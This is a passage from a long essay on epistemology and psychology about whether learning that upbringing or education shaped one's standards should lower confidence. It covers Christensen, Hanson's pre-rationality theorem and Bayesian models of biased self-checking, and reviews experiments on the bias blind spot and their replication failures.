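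Real people also depend much less on a single belief than Ben does. Someone with a very strict religious or political upbringing still learns to count, recognise faces and notice when people are lying, and hardly any of this rests on a doctrine. Many doctrines include an explanation of why outsiders reject them, for example that outsiders are corrupt. A believer who sets the doctrine aside must also set aside that explanation, so she cannot use it to dismiss what outsiders tell her.

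This does not fully solve the problem, because many people are somewhere between Ann and Ben. The more of a person's beliefs depend on the one in doubt, the more she has to set aside, and the less she has left that could show she is mistaken. Christensen's view has a similar consequence. Critics of independence requirements worried that if people had to set aside everything in dispute, they would have to defer to a conspiracy theorist who rejects most of what they believe. Defenders replied that people would then have no strong independent reason to think the conspiracy theorist reliable either. Christensen adds that their default trust in themselves would therefore mostly survive. But the conspiracy theorist's trust in himself would survive for the same reason.

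It might help to change Vavova's principle slightly, so that people may still use a belief against themselves. The point of setting a belief aside is to stop them from using it to decide in their own favour. Suppose Ben's beliefs, including the doctrine, imply that people who receive this kind of training are usually wrong. Then he has reason to doubt the doctrine, even though none of his beliefs is independent of it. The change would still not help someone whose doctrine also taught him that the training was harmless.

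### How much to set aside

People who are less deeply influenced than Ben have to decide how much to set aside. It might be enough to set aside the particular episode of reasoning that led to the belief. Han van Wietmarschen argues for this in cases such as a quick disagreement over a test question, where a friend's different answer suggests only that somebody made a mistake on that occasion. In *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, Brauer also distinguishes a single episode of reasoning from the type of reasoning it belongs to.

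Christensen replies with the example of a pilot who may be short of oxygen. She can know about the danger before she reads her fuel gauges, so she has reason to distrust any calculation she makes from them, however often she repeats it. Someone whose education shaped their standards has a similar problem, because those standards will also affect any attempt to recheck an argument.

Christensen proposes setting aside only the direct support that evidence gives to a conclusion, because ignoring the evidence altogether would exclude too much. Suppose two friends disagree about their shares of a restaurant bill. One knows that the other is bad at calculations involving sevens, and the total contains three sevens. He should take this into account, but he couldn't if he had to ignore the figures on the bill. Under Christensen's proposal, he can't count the figures in favour of the answer he calculated,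 but he can still treat them as a reason to think that his friend made a mistake.

On difficult questions it may be impossible to list the relevant evidence. Scientists who disagree about whether volcanoes or a meteor killed the dinosaurs, for example, draw on geology, biology, astronomy and archaeology. Christensen suggests that they set aside the direct support that *all* their evidence gives to either answer. They would still take into account which conclusion they reached from that evidence and what kind of reasoning they used.

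He illustrates this with a doctor, Freny, who uses a single blood test to rule out two diseases. She needs only simple reasoning to rule out the first, but complex statistics to rule out the second. She then learns that she has taken a drug that affects only complex statistical reasoning. Even after setting aside what the test directly shows, she knows that she ruled out the first disease by reasoning the drug does not affect, so she can remain confident about that disease, but she should lose confidence about the second.

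Christensen is not certain this approach will always work. He leaves open what people should do when evidence casts doubt on their ability to assess their own reliability. Cohen might well have such evidence, since learning philosophy includes learning how to judge arguments about reliability. He also knows much less about Oxford's effects on him than Freny knows about the drug, so he cannot easily separate the reasoning Oxford affected from the reasoning it didn't.

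### Whether this throws away good reasons

Alicia has a valid argument from premises she has every reason to accept, but Christensen says she should be no more confident than a statistic about the drug warrants. Philosophers including Thomas Kelly, Brian Weatherson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio have argued against views of this kind.

According to Christensen, Kelly accepts that people should often lose confidence when an expert disagrees with them, but denies that they need to set anything aside. He thinks it is enough to follow the ordinary rule of believing what their total evidence supports, including the expert's opinion. With that opinion included, their evidence may no longer support their original belief, in which case they cannot use that belief to dismiss the expert.

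Christensen responds with two versions of a maths test that asks for 2.5 × (9 − 3). One version is multiple choice with five options, and the student knows that the position of the right answer is random. Before reading the question, she gives each option a 20% chance. She then works out that the answer is 15, becomes almost certain, and rightly ignores the earlier 20%. In the other version, she has to write the answer herself, and after working out that it is 15, she learns that she has taken a drug that makes people get the right answer only 20% of the time. Her confidence should drop to about 20%.

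In both versions her total evidence includes a question whose answer has to be 15 and a statistic that points to 20%. Telling her to consider all of it does not explain why the statistic should matter so much more in the version with the drug. Christensen's explanation is that only the drug gives her reason to doubt her calculation, so she has to set it aside only in that version. This is a good reply to Kelly because it suggests that people need something like independence to work out what their total evidence supports.

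Kelly also describes someone who dismisses a Holocaust denier because the historical evidence strongly supports that the Holocaust happened and the denier doesn't know that evidence. This reason seems to rely on the belief the denier disputes. Christensen says the person could instead point out that she has studied the subject in museums or college courses and the denier has not. By contrast, a weather forecaster cannot dismiss a colleague who has the same data and an equally good record, even if the data do favour her own prediction. If people could cite the evidence itself, the forecaster could dismiss the colleague too.

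Another objection is that setting one's reasoning aside may start a regress. If Alicia has to treat her conclusion as a reading from an instrument, she must reason about what the reading shows, and perhaps she should treat that reasoning as a reading too. Schoenfield mentions this objection in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, connecting it with Staffel and Lasonen-Aarnio, and replies that people can treat some complex reasoning this way without doing the same for every inference. Alicia can stop the regress at once because her drug affects only reasoning about birthdays, but people who doubt their standards as a whole have no such obvious place to stop.

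Some philosophers think both sides are partly right. Schoenfield notes that Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes evaluations of people's dispositions from other evaluations. On such a view, 99% confidence might be the right response to Alicia's evidence even though a habit of ignoring warnings about drugs is bad. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, argues that what "ought" refers to depends on context, so different answers about what people in Alicia's position ought to believe can be true in different contexts. Staffel, in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes the attitudes people form as conclusions from those they hold while still reasoning. These distinctions may explain why the dispute is so hard to settle, but Alicia would still need to know how much to bet on her answer.

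Silva (2016), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues against a compromise under which learning about the origins of a belief never makes it less justified, but people who become slightly less confident are still reasonable, in the sense of blameless. His example is Reggie, who finds about two dozen arguments for God convincing and later learns that he would have rejected them if he had grown up elsewhere. Under the compromise, Reggie could reasonably become a little less confident while reasonably believing that his evidence supports exactly his original confidence. Silva thinks nobody can reasonably hold an opinion while being sure that their evidence supports a different one. He concludes that what Reggie learned must have made his original confidence less justified.

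### Looking for more evidence

People can also respond to an influence by investigating it, as Jane did when she phoned the library. In another of Yarandi's examples, a gray case, Silvia is a historian of medicine who grew up in a communist household and considers herself apolitical. She finds documents showing that the Soviet Union contained an outbreak of plague in the late 1930s. Her friend Sarah, who has not read the documents, says Silvia should not trust her judgement of them because of her upbringing.

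Yarandi suggests that Silvia could try to find out how strong the influence is, for example by taking psychological tests of her attitudes to communists. She could also look for more documents, or show the ones she has to people who grew up differently and see whether they draw the same conclusion. Yarandi thinks she would deserve credit for doing any of these things but no blame for doing none of them, because people's only duty as believers is to respond properly to the evidence they already have.

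This is largely compatible with Vavova's principle, under which a weak reason for doubt might require only a small loss of confidence. But it is odd to excuse Silvia from checking if she could easily check. People who rely on the merits reply claim that they judged well, so it seems fair to expect them to make some effort to find out whether they did.

More evidence can make an influence harmless. Dan, another of Yarandi's characters, became biased against whatever his abusive father believed, including that the sun goes round the earth. He later took a doctorate in astronomy, and his evidence is now so strong that the bias hardly matters. Silvia is unlikely to find anything so conclusive, and she would read any new documents with the sympathies Sarah suspects her of, so a reader with a different upbringing would be a better check.

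Suitable readers can be hard to find. Yarandi recalls a conversation with a Persian friend about the International Monetary Fund's advice to developing countries. Sociology students at the friend's university were sceptical of the advice, and economics students thought it was sound. The friend believed that each group's professors had indoctrinated them. She said, perhaps jokingly, that she would take a philosopher's judgement more seriously, but Yarandi, a philosopher, had no opinion on the subject.

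## What probability theory says about checking oneself

A person who suspects that her education biased her can still check an argument herself and ask someone else to check it. She can use probability theory to estimate how much each check is worth.

### A checker who may be biased

Suppose Tessa is about to check an argument that is as likely to be sound as flawed. An unbiased checker passes 90% of sound arguments and 10% of flawed ones, while a biased checker passes everything. Tessa's teachers all accepted the argument's conclusion, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that they made her a biased checker. She reads the argument carefully and passes it.

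If Tessa were certain that she was unbiased, her passing the argument would raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to 90%. If she is not certain, the probability rises by less. Among 200 people in her position, 100 would have sound arguments and 100 would have flawed ones, and half of each group would be biased. All 50 biased people in each group would pass their arguments, as would 45 of the unbiased people with sound arguments and 5 of those with flawed ones. So 150 people would pass their arguments, and 95 of them, or about 63%, would have sound ones.

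Further verdicts would change the probabilities as follows, if an unbiased checker's errors are independent each time:

| Verdicts | Chance the argument is sound | Chance Tessa is biased |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| Tessa passes it once | 63% | 67% |
| Tessa passes it twice | 64% | 71% |
| Tessa passes it ten times | 57% | 85% |
| Tessa and an unbiased outsider both pass it | 94% | 55% |
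| Tessa passes it and an unbiased outsider fails it | 16% | 85% |
| Tessa fails it | 10% | 0% |

Rechecking barely helps, and even that small gain depends on the errors in the two checks being independent. If Tessa only repeats what she remembers thinking the first time, she should stay at 63%. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) applies the same rule to AI models, whose predictions should not change when a new report only relays evidence they already have.

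Ten passes in a row are weaker evidence that an argument is sound than a single pass. If Tessa is unbiased, she makes a mistake one time in ten, so she would pass a sound argument ten times in a row only about 35% of the time, whereas if she is biased, she would always do so. An unbroken run of passes is therefore much stronger evidence that she is biased than that the argument is sound.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) shows the same pattern in other settings, including a laboratory test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. For most pots the test is wrong 30% of the time, but 1% contain an additive that makes them test as British 90% of the time, wherever they were made. After five British results in a row, a pot is about 95% likely to be British. Further British results make the additive a more likely explanation, so the probability of a British origin falls back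 towards 50%.

Their model gives a similar result for police line-ups. Suppose a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before any witness identifies them, and there is a 1% chance that the line-up was biased against them. Then no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% likely. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict.

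A dissenting verdict would also help Tessa. If she passed the argument twice and failed it once, the fail would prove that she was unbiased. All three verdicts would then count in full, and the argument would be 90% likely to be sound, so she should be much more confident in it than after ten passes.

Rechecking is a good remedy for faults such as carelessness, though a poor one for bias. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or no better than a randomiser. They proved that a second positive report from the same instrument always adds support, partly because a randomiser is less likely than a reliable instrument to repeat a result. Suppose Tessa's only worry were a 50% chance that she was too tired to do better than toss a coin. If the argument passed her check once, it would be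 70% likely to be sound, rising to 80% after two passes and 87% after three.

### Outsiders and unwelcome verdicts

If the argument also passes an unbiased outsider's check, the probability rises from 63% to 94%, but Tessa has to find someone who does not share her possible bias. If she asks a fellow student who is biased if and only if she is, a pass would raise it only to 64%, the same as if the argument passed her own second check. A pass from someone at another school, with an independent 50% chance of being biased towards the same conclusion, would raise it to 75%.

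Such figures are hard to work out for real people. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out that two doctors may give the same diagnosis because they had similar training, used the same test results or talked to each other. Each possibility needs a different model. Pilditch and colleagues also argue that the usual Bayesian tools fail even for a small social network in which the people one consults also consult one another.

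In the example, a biased checker never fails an argument, so if Tessa fails this one, she must be unbiased. The probability that the argument is sound then drops to 10%, just as it would if she had never doubted herself. Even if biased checkers failed one argument in 20 at random, the probability would drop to about 14%. By the same reasoning, an Oxford graduate of Cohen's generation who came to agree with Quine would have had less reason than Cohen to suspect that Oxford had influenced their verdict.

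This works only for people who know the direction of their bias. A student who has rebelled against her teachers may be too ready to fail arguments for their views, in which case she should be more suspicious of a fail than of a pass.

### Where the 50% comes from

These results depend on Tessa's estimate that she is 50% likely to be biased. If she had put it at 5%, one pass would have taken her to 86%. But she makes this estimate using standards that her teachers may have shaped. If they taught her to check arguments leniently, they may also have taught her to think lenient checking is rigorous. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) cites psychological research suggesting that people think they resist undesirable influences better than others do, and that they are more influenced than they realise.

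Tessa can test her estimate. After she passes the original argument, a friend could give her a deliberately flawed argument for the same conclusion. If she rejects this argument, she is unbiased, and her pass on the original is worth the full 90%. If she passes it, the chance that she is biased rises from 67% to 95%. The test works only if she can recognise the mistake. A missing step in a proof would work, but an absurd premise would not work if her training had made it seem obvious to her.

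*Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes a similar problem with testimony. People use background beliefs to decide which sources to trust, then discount evidence from sources they distrust and so cannot use it to correct those beliefs. One proposed remedy is to add a second level of beliefs about how to rate sources, for example by how accurate their predictions have been. This may help, but a person's standards also affect her beliefs at that level.

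### Why standards approve of themselves

People with bad standards may not notice that those standards are inaccurate, because people usually have to estimate accuracy with the standards they already have. This tends to favour those standards. The squared-error score that Schoenfield used in her argument about arbitrary beliefs shows why.

Suppose Ruth thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and Omar thinks it is 20% likely. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, Ruth's credence of 0.8 will score (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false. She therefore expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 for herself and 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52 for Omar. Omar expects 0.16 for himself and 0.52 for Ruth.

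Someone with credence *p* expects a credence of *x* to score *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)². Only (*x* − *p*)² depends on *x*, and it is smallest when *x* equals *p*. So everyone expects their own credence to score best, however they arrived at it.

Ruth can still expect people who know more than she does to score better, and someone who had already seen the answer to score 0. But given her evidence, she cannot expect any other fixed credence to score better than hers. For the same reason, a graduate in Elga's Different Standards finds nothing wrong by his own standards, and Schoenfield's Sally can sincerely think that her standards are the best guide to the truth.

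In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis called a method of reasoning "immodest" if someone who used it to estimate the accuracy of all the available methods would find none more accurate than it. He considered whether immodesty is a reason to trust a method. He compared the problem to choosing between consumer magazines that rate one another, since a reader would have to know which magazine to trust before using its ratings.

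Lewis thought immodesty was necessary but far too easy to achieve. It is necessary because anyone whose method implies that a rival is more accurate should switch to the rival. To show how easy it is, he borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees that it is. Immodesty is therefore not enough reason to adopt a method.

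Whether a person's own method looks best to her also depends on how she measures accuracy. If the penalty were the distance from the truth rather than its square, Ruth would expect a penalty of 0.32 from her credence of 0.8 and only 0.2 from being certain that the claim is true, so her own credence would not look best to her.

Lewis tested the idea on a family of methods, described by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that add imaginary cases to the ones a person has observed. Suppose 8 of 10 balls drawn from a bag are red and 2 are blue. A method that adds 5 imaginary red balls and 5 imaginary blue ones gives a 65% probability that the next ball is red, while a method that adds none gives 80%.

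Using Carnap's measure of accuracy, Lewis proved that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given evidence. Sometimes it is the method with no imaginary cases, under which someone who had seen a single red ball would be certain that the next would be red. Lewis thought this absurd and preferred to blame the measure. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), he reported Stephen Spielman's proposal to disregard accuracy in circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. With that change, all of Carnap's methods are immodest on any evidence, so immodesty does not help in choosing between them.

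### Hanson's theorem

A person's standards may meet their own criteria and still look suspicious to someone who considers where they came from. The economist Robin Hanson (2006) formalized this suspicion as a theorem in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. In his model, a person's prior covers every possible state of the world, so it also determines how she will respond to any evidence and thus serves as her standards.

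Bayesian models normally treat everyone's priors as known, so they can't represent uncertainty about how people came to have them. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage at which a person does not yet know which prior she or anyone else will get. The person's pre-prior is her probability distribution at that stage. It covers every combination of a state of the world and an assignment of priors to people, so it can represent her beliefs about how genes or upbringing produce priors.

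Hanson assumes a condition he calls pre-rationality. If a person updates her pre-prior on who got which prior, she must end up with the prior she was given. In symbols, *q*(*E* | *p*₁, …, *pₙ*) = *pᵢ*(*E*), where *q* is the pre-prior of person *i*, *E* is any event, and *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the priors people get. This must hold for every prior she thinks she might have been given, as well as for the one she has.

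His main example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Suppose Ruth's prior probability for an open universe is 80% and Omar's is 20%. Ruth thinks that chance could just as easily have swapped their priors, whether the universe is open or closed. She would then learn nothing about the universe from finding out which prior she got, so her pre-prior must give an open universe the same probability either way. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 80% if she got her actual prior and 20% if she got Omar's. Ruth can therefore be pre-rational only if she gives up her belief about the swap or the two priors are the same.

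She could meet it by believing that the process tended to give her a prior that favoured the truth. If she thinks the two assignments were equally likely overall, she must believe she had an 80% chance of getting her actual prior if the universe is open, but only a 20% chance if it is closed. Hanson proves that she must also treat other people's priors as irrelevant to the size of the universe, except to the extent that they correlate with her own. If Omar is pre-rational, he must believe the same about his prior, so the two will disagree about where priors come from. This is the origin dispute in Hanson's title.

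The theorem does not rule out such a dispute, but Hanson argues separately that each side's belief is hard to reconcile with science. If there were genes for optimism and pessimism, a girl might inherit her mother's optimism or her father's pessimism, and her sister would have the same chances. Under Mendel's rules, neither sister would be more likely to inherit optimism when optimism is justified. Hanson also sees little reason to think that some children are better than others at picking up the most accurate elements of their culture. He concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

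This conclusion has large consequences because of a 1976 result by Robert Aumann. As Cowen and Hanson explain it, Bayesians with the same prior cannot disagree once they are mutually aware of each other's opinions, even if their evidence differs. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post written twelve years after his paper, Hanson sums up what people with different priors must each believe as "my prior had special origins". Cohen believed nothing like this about Oxford. If he and the Harvard graduates differed only in their priors, he could not keep his prior and be pre-rational.

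### Whether the theorem escapes the circle

Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected with the example of a robot. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski's review of the dispute, describes a version in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether the robot will expect other coins to land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot violates no law of probability, but it can be pre-rational only if it thinks the programmer's toss was somehow connected with the other tosses. Dai complained that Hanson does not explain how someone in this position should become pre-rational. Hanson replied that a procedure for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask, and that he was only proposing one more constraint.

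Self-approval keeps the robot from moving its credence from two-thirds to one-half, though it seems obvious that it should. The robot expects to score about 0.22 if it stays and 0.25 if it moves, where lower scores are better. The programmer, who knows that the coins are fair, expects it to score about 0.28 if it stays and 0.25 if it moves. Hanson wants the robot to take something like the programmer's view, but nothing in the robot's prior gives it a reason to.

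Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot, but doubts that a condition about pre-priors can bind an agent that has no pre-prior. He suggests that if cosmic rays sometimes altered a robot's beliefs, its designers could build it to correct them when it found evidence of damage. Such a robot could repair itself as long as the damage was not too extensive.

Dai also argued that pre-rationality commits people to thinking that a rational process created them. Hanson did not accept this, but pre-rationality still seems too strict. Suppose that a nurse tossed a coin when Ruth was born, and that if it had landed tails, the nurse would have given Ruth a drug that made her certain that fleas sing. The coin landed heads. Ruth should think that fleas would have been just as silent if it had landed tails, but pre-rationality requires her to think that they would certainly have sung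 if the drug had given her the other prior. Hanson could make an exception for defective priors, but people would have to decide which priors were defective, and an Oxford graduate might decide that the priors of Harvard graduates were defective.

In *Reflections on Prerationality*, Dai asked why the same reasoning should not apply to values. People also get their values partly by chance, so the reasoning seems to imply that they should all have the same values, which he considered absurd. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world and should not change when only the believer changes, whereas values are about the person who has them. The realists whom Street criticises could not give this answer.

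Under Hanson's theorem, Ruth has to ask whether her prior had a special origin rather than whether it is accurate. She still needs her prior to answer, so the check remains circular. For example, a believer who thinks that God gave true priors only to members of her own church can be perfectly pre-rational.

The step back is still useful to people who have no such story. Ruth and Omar disagree about the universe, but they probably agree about Mendel's rules, which they could test by growing peas. If they conclude that neither of their priors was special, they know that at least one of them should change, but they still have to decide what to change to. Demski reads Hanson as recommending that people move towards the average for their species. This would remove differences that come from individual genes but leave any bias that all humans share, such as the one Street thinks natural selection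 may have given them.

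## Experiments on whether people can detect bias in their own judgement

Elga's pilot cannot feel that she is short of oxygen, and the volunteer in Vavova's Primed case cannot feel the effect of the hidden cues. Philosophers can stipulate this because the characters are invented. Psychologists have studied whether it is true of real people. Most of their evidence suggests that people are poor at noticing their own biases, but one of the experiments most directly relevant to standards did not replicate.

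### The bias blind spot

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked people how prone they were to biases such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances. People rated themselves as less prone than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, the researchers explained to participants that people tend to rate themselves as better than average. Participants who had just rated themselves that way still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

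Irene Scopelliti and colleagues reported in 2015 that only one of 661 adults said they were more biased than the average person. This does not prove that any particular person was wrong, because some people really are less biased than average. Even most people could be less biased than average if a few were extremely biased, but it is hard to believe that almost everybody is.

The blind spot has replicated well. In 2021, Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated two of the 2002 studies in three experiments with 969 participants. They published their plans before collecting the data, and again found that people rated themselves as less biased than others.

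Pronin and Matthew Kugler proposed in 2007 that this blind spot arises because people judge whether others are biased by their actions, but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for signs of bias. Since a bias seldom appears as a conscious thought, they find no signs and conclude that they are unbiased. Participants who read what another person had been thinking still showed the blind spot, because they gave that person's thoughts less weight than their own. But participants who first learned how much of human judgement is unconscious did not claim to be less biased than their peers.

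People who reply that they judged an argument on its merits are often reporting the result of this kind of search. Cohen remembered working through Quine's arguments and finding them bad, and he did not remember deferring to his teachers. If Pronin and Kugler are right, he would have had the same memories even if he had deferred to his teachers.

Joyce Ehrlinger, Thomas Gilovich and Ross found in 2005 that people are more willing to admit to bias in general than in any particular judgement. They also found that people tend to think their own connection to an issue helps them see it accurately, but that an opponent's connection biases the opponent. Elga credits Pronin and colleagues with this contrast between enlightening and biasing influences, and uses it to describe two ways Cohen might react to the news about Oxford. The experiments suggest that Oxford and Harvard graduates would both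 tend to see their own school's influence as the enlightening one.

Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had blind spots about classic reasoning errors at least as large as other people's. People who had no blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. Admitting that one is probably as biased as everyone else may therefore be more accurate, but it does not remove the bias.

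### Shifting what counts as merit

These studies measure what people believe about their biases. Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (not the philosopher G. A. Cohen) came closer to measuring an influence on standards in *Constructed Criteria* (2005).

Participants in one experiment assessed applicants for police chief, a stereotypically male job. Some credentials suited a streetwise officer and others suited an educated administrator, and the researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each set.

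Uhlmann and Cohen found that participants favoured men for a job by changing their view of what the job required. Participants rated credentials as more important when the man had them, but did not think that the men were tougher or communicated better than women with the same credentials. When the job was professor of women's studies, participants shifted the criteria in favour of women.

The participants could sincerely say they had judged on the merits. Those who shifted their criteria most readily also considered themselves more objective. In a second paper, from 2007, Uhlmann and Cohen reported that prompting people to think of themselves as objective made them rely more on their sexist beliefs.

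Nora could catch herself by comparing what she had said about different plays, but each participant saw only one arrangement of credentials and so had nothing to compare. Researchers can detect the shift only by comparing groups, which does not show them which people shifted. Suppose 60 out of 100 people call education essential when the man has it, and only 40 out of 100 do when the woman has it. If the man's sex never made anyone value education less, it changed the answers of 20 people in the first group, and the other 40 who called education essential would have said so anyway. Someone in that group who called education essential could therefore infer a one in three chance that the man's sex had swayed them, but could not find out by introspection whether it had.

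Even so, this figure would be useful, because it is the kind of independent estimate that Tessa needed of her own bias. But it would apply only to people and influences similar to those in the experiment. Nobody has randomly assigned children to upbringings and compared their standards 20 years later, so Cohen could not look up a figure for Oxford's influence.

### The finding reverses

Uhlmann later helped to retest his own work. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) combined materials from the first experiment in the 2005 paper and an experiment in the 2007 paper in a much larger study. The researchers considered the original samples small, and published their predictions and methods of analysis in advance.

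The original results did not replicate, and some reversed. In the replication, male participants slightly preferred women for police chief, by about 0.13 standard deviations, while female participants had no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on participants' criteria. Participants who considered themselves especially objective shifted their criteria, but in favour of women. Prompting men to feel objective also made them rate women more favourably, whereas the earlier work had found the opposite.

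The results may differ because the first ones were a fluke of small samples, or because attitudes changed in the 15 years between the studies. Tierney and colleagues put most weight on a third possibility, that people who take part in many studies have learned to recognise this kind of study and don't want to look sexist. Participants who had been in a similar study before were indeed more likely to favour women. If this explanation is right, the experiment measured how people behave when they suspect a test for bias, which may differ from how they behave when hiring.

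In another well-known study of hiring, Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues reported in 2012 that scientists were biased against women applying for a job. Close replications found a bias against men, according to *Scientific Rigor versus Rigor Posturing*, a post on the blog Unsafe Science by one of the researchers who ran them.

These reversals weaken the case that people redefine merit to favour men, and they leave little solid evidence that people redefine merit at all. They also show that the direction of a bias is hard to guess. Before releasing their results, Tierney and colleagues asked 194 researchers to predict them, and 184 expected male participants to discriminate against women. On average they predicted a preference for men of about 0.36 standard deviations. The forecasters' own beliefs about gender did not affect their accuracy. Correcting for the bias that nearly all of these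 experts expected would have made the men's judgements less even-handed.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

If people adjust their criteria to suit a conclusion, choosing the criteria first should prevent this. Uhlmann and Cohen tested this in 2005 by having some participants commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex, and found that discrimination disappeared in this group. The 2020 study did not retest this experiment, and it found no overall shift in criteria, so it is unclear how much adjustment there was to prevent.

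In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. The studies used different methods and reached opposite conclusions. Students on each side thought the study that supported their view was better, whichever method it used.

Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, used a similar design to study beliefs about child care. Participants read about research comparing children in day care with children looked after at home. One method assigned children at random, and the other compared children who were already in day care with similar children at home. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they saw the results. Those who did not tended to reject the method whose results contradicted their beliefs.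 This tendency disappeared among those who committed first, who also changed their beliefs more in response to the research.

Ebersole found a related effect when people judged themselves. Participants either predicted how well they would do on a difficult anagram task or reported afterwards how well they had expected to do. Those who reported afterwards tended to give expectations closer to their actual scores, which left them a smaller gap to explain, and they revised their opinion of their verbal ability less.

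However, the people who judged the child-care research after seeing its results were not necessarily irrational. Suppose a parent is 90% confident that home care is better, and thinks a study is as likely to be sound as flawed. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one gets it half the time. If the study favours home care, she should think it 62% likely to be sound. If it favours day care, she should think it only 26% likely to be sound. She can therefore rate identical methods differently without bias, because a surprising result is some evidence that the study is flawed. But a result favouring day care should still lower her confidence in home care from 90% to about 79%, whereas someone who dismissed the study completely would not lower it at all.

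Tierney and colleagues reanalysed Ebersole's data to see whether people were defending what they believed or what they wanted to be true. They looked at parents and future parents who thought home care was better but used day care or planned to. A 2011 experiment by Anthony Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross had found that such people favoured whichever research method made day care look harmless. In Ebersole's much larger sample, they favoured whichever method supported their belief that home care was better, even though this was bad news for them. Parents were no more or less biased than people who only intended to have children.

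This makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation of the results, and prior belief a more likely one, which partly supports and partly weakens the merits reply. A person who doubts a study because of a prior belief may be reasoning well, but if their upbringing gave them that belief, it also influences how they assess any study that could correct it.

Desires and values may still have some influence of their own. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* (Colombo, Bucher and Inbar, 2015) found that people rated a scientific hypothesis as a worse explanation if it was morally offensive, even after the researchers controlled for how likely participants had thought it was beforehand. Offering money for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which suggests that people were not just being careless.

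Committing to criteria in advance prevents people from choosing them to fit the result, but it doesn't correct criteria that were bad from the start. If Nora's upbringing taught her to value plot over wit, she will write down before the play starts that plot matters most, and apply this faithfully to every play. In Elga's terms, committing in advance helps in Same Standards, where graduates break their own rules, but not in Different Standards. Cohen would have benefited most from writing down what would count as a good argument against the analytic/synthetic distinction before he left Montreal, because by the time he read Quine he had already spent a year at Oxford.

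People on opposite sides can avoid part of this problem by agreeing on criteria, as some believers and doubters about AI risk have tried. Another option is to hide information that might trigger a bias. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) applies this approach to political bias. For example, a reader could assess a study's methods without seeing its results. This is harder with a philosophical argument, because readers usually have to know the conclusion to judge whether the premises support it.

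### Considering the opposite

People who have already seen the result can still ask how they would have reacted to a different one. Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They again gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about deterrence. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

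The second instruction reduced bias more than the first. It also did so in a parallel experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also reduced bias, even without an instruction to consider it.

Pronin and Kugler's explanation of the blind spot helps explain this. Someone who tries to be unbiased searches their thoughts for bias, finds none and carries on. Considering the opposite gives them something else to examine. A supporter of the death penalty who is about to dismiss a study for covering only a few states can ask whether that would have bothered them if the study had found that executions deter murder. If it wouldn't have, they can see that they were applying a double standard, even if they never felt biased.

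Cohen could have done something similar at Oxford. If he thought that one of Quine's arguments failed because it relied on a vague notion of meaning, he could have asked whether he would accept an equally vague argument from Strawson. If he wouldn't, that would be some reassurance that he wasn't applying a double standard. But he would have had to imagine his reaction accurately, using judgement that Oxford had also trained. A better test would have been for a friend to remove the names from the arguments and swap their conclusions, although an Oxford philosopher would probably have recognised most of them.

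Considering the opposite, like committing in advance, mainly exposes inconsistency. The experiments measured bias by whether people treated similar evidence differently depending on what it supported, so they would not have detected bias in someone who applied the same bad standard to everything.

### When people think an explanation debunks a belief

The remedies are of little use to people who see no reason to try them. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo ran five experiments with American adults recruited online to study what makes people think that the origin of a belief counts against it.

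In the first experiment, 173 participants read about Michael, who has a brain scan while thinking about one of his beliefs. The beliefs ranged from the existence of God to the germ theory of disease. Michael learns that a certain region of his brain was active, and later reads about that region in a reliable textbook. Participants then said how his confidence in the belief should change, on a scale from −3 to 3.

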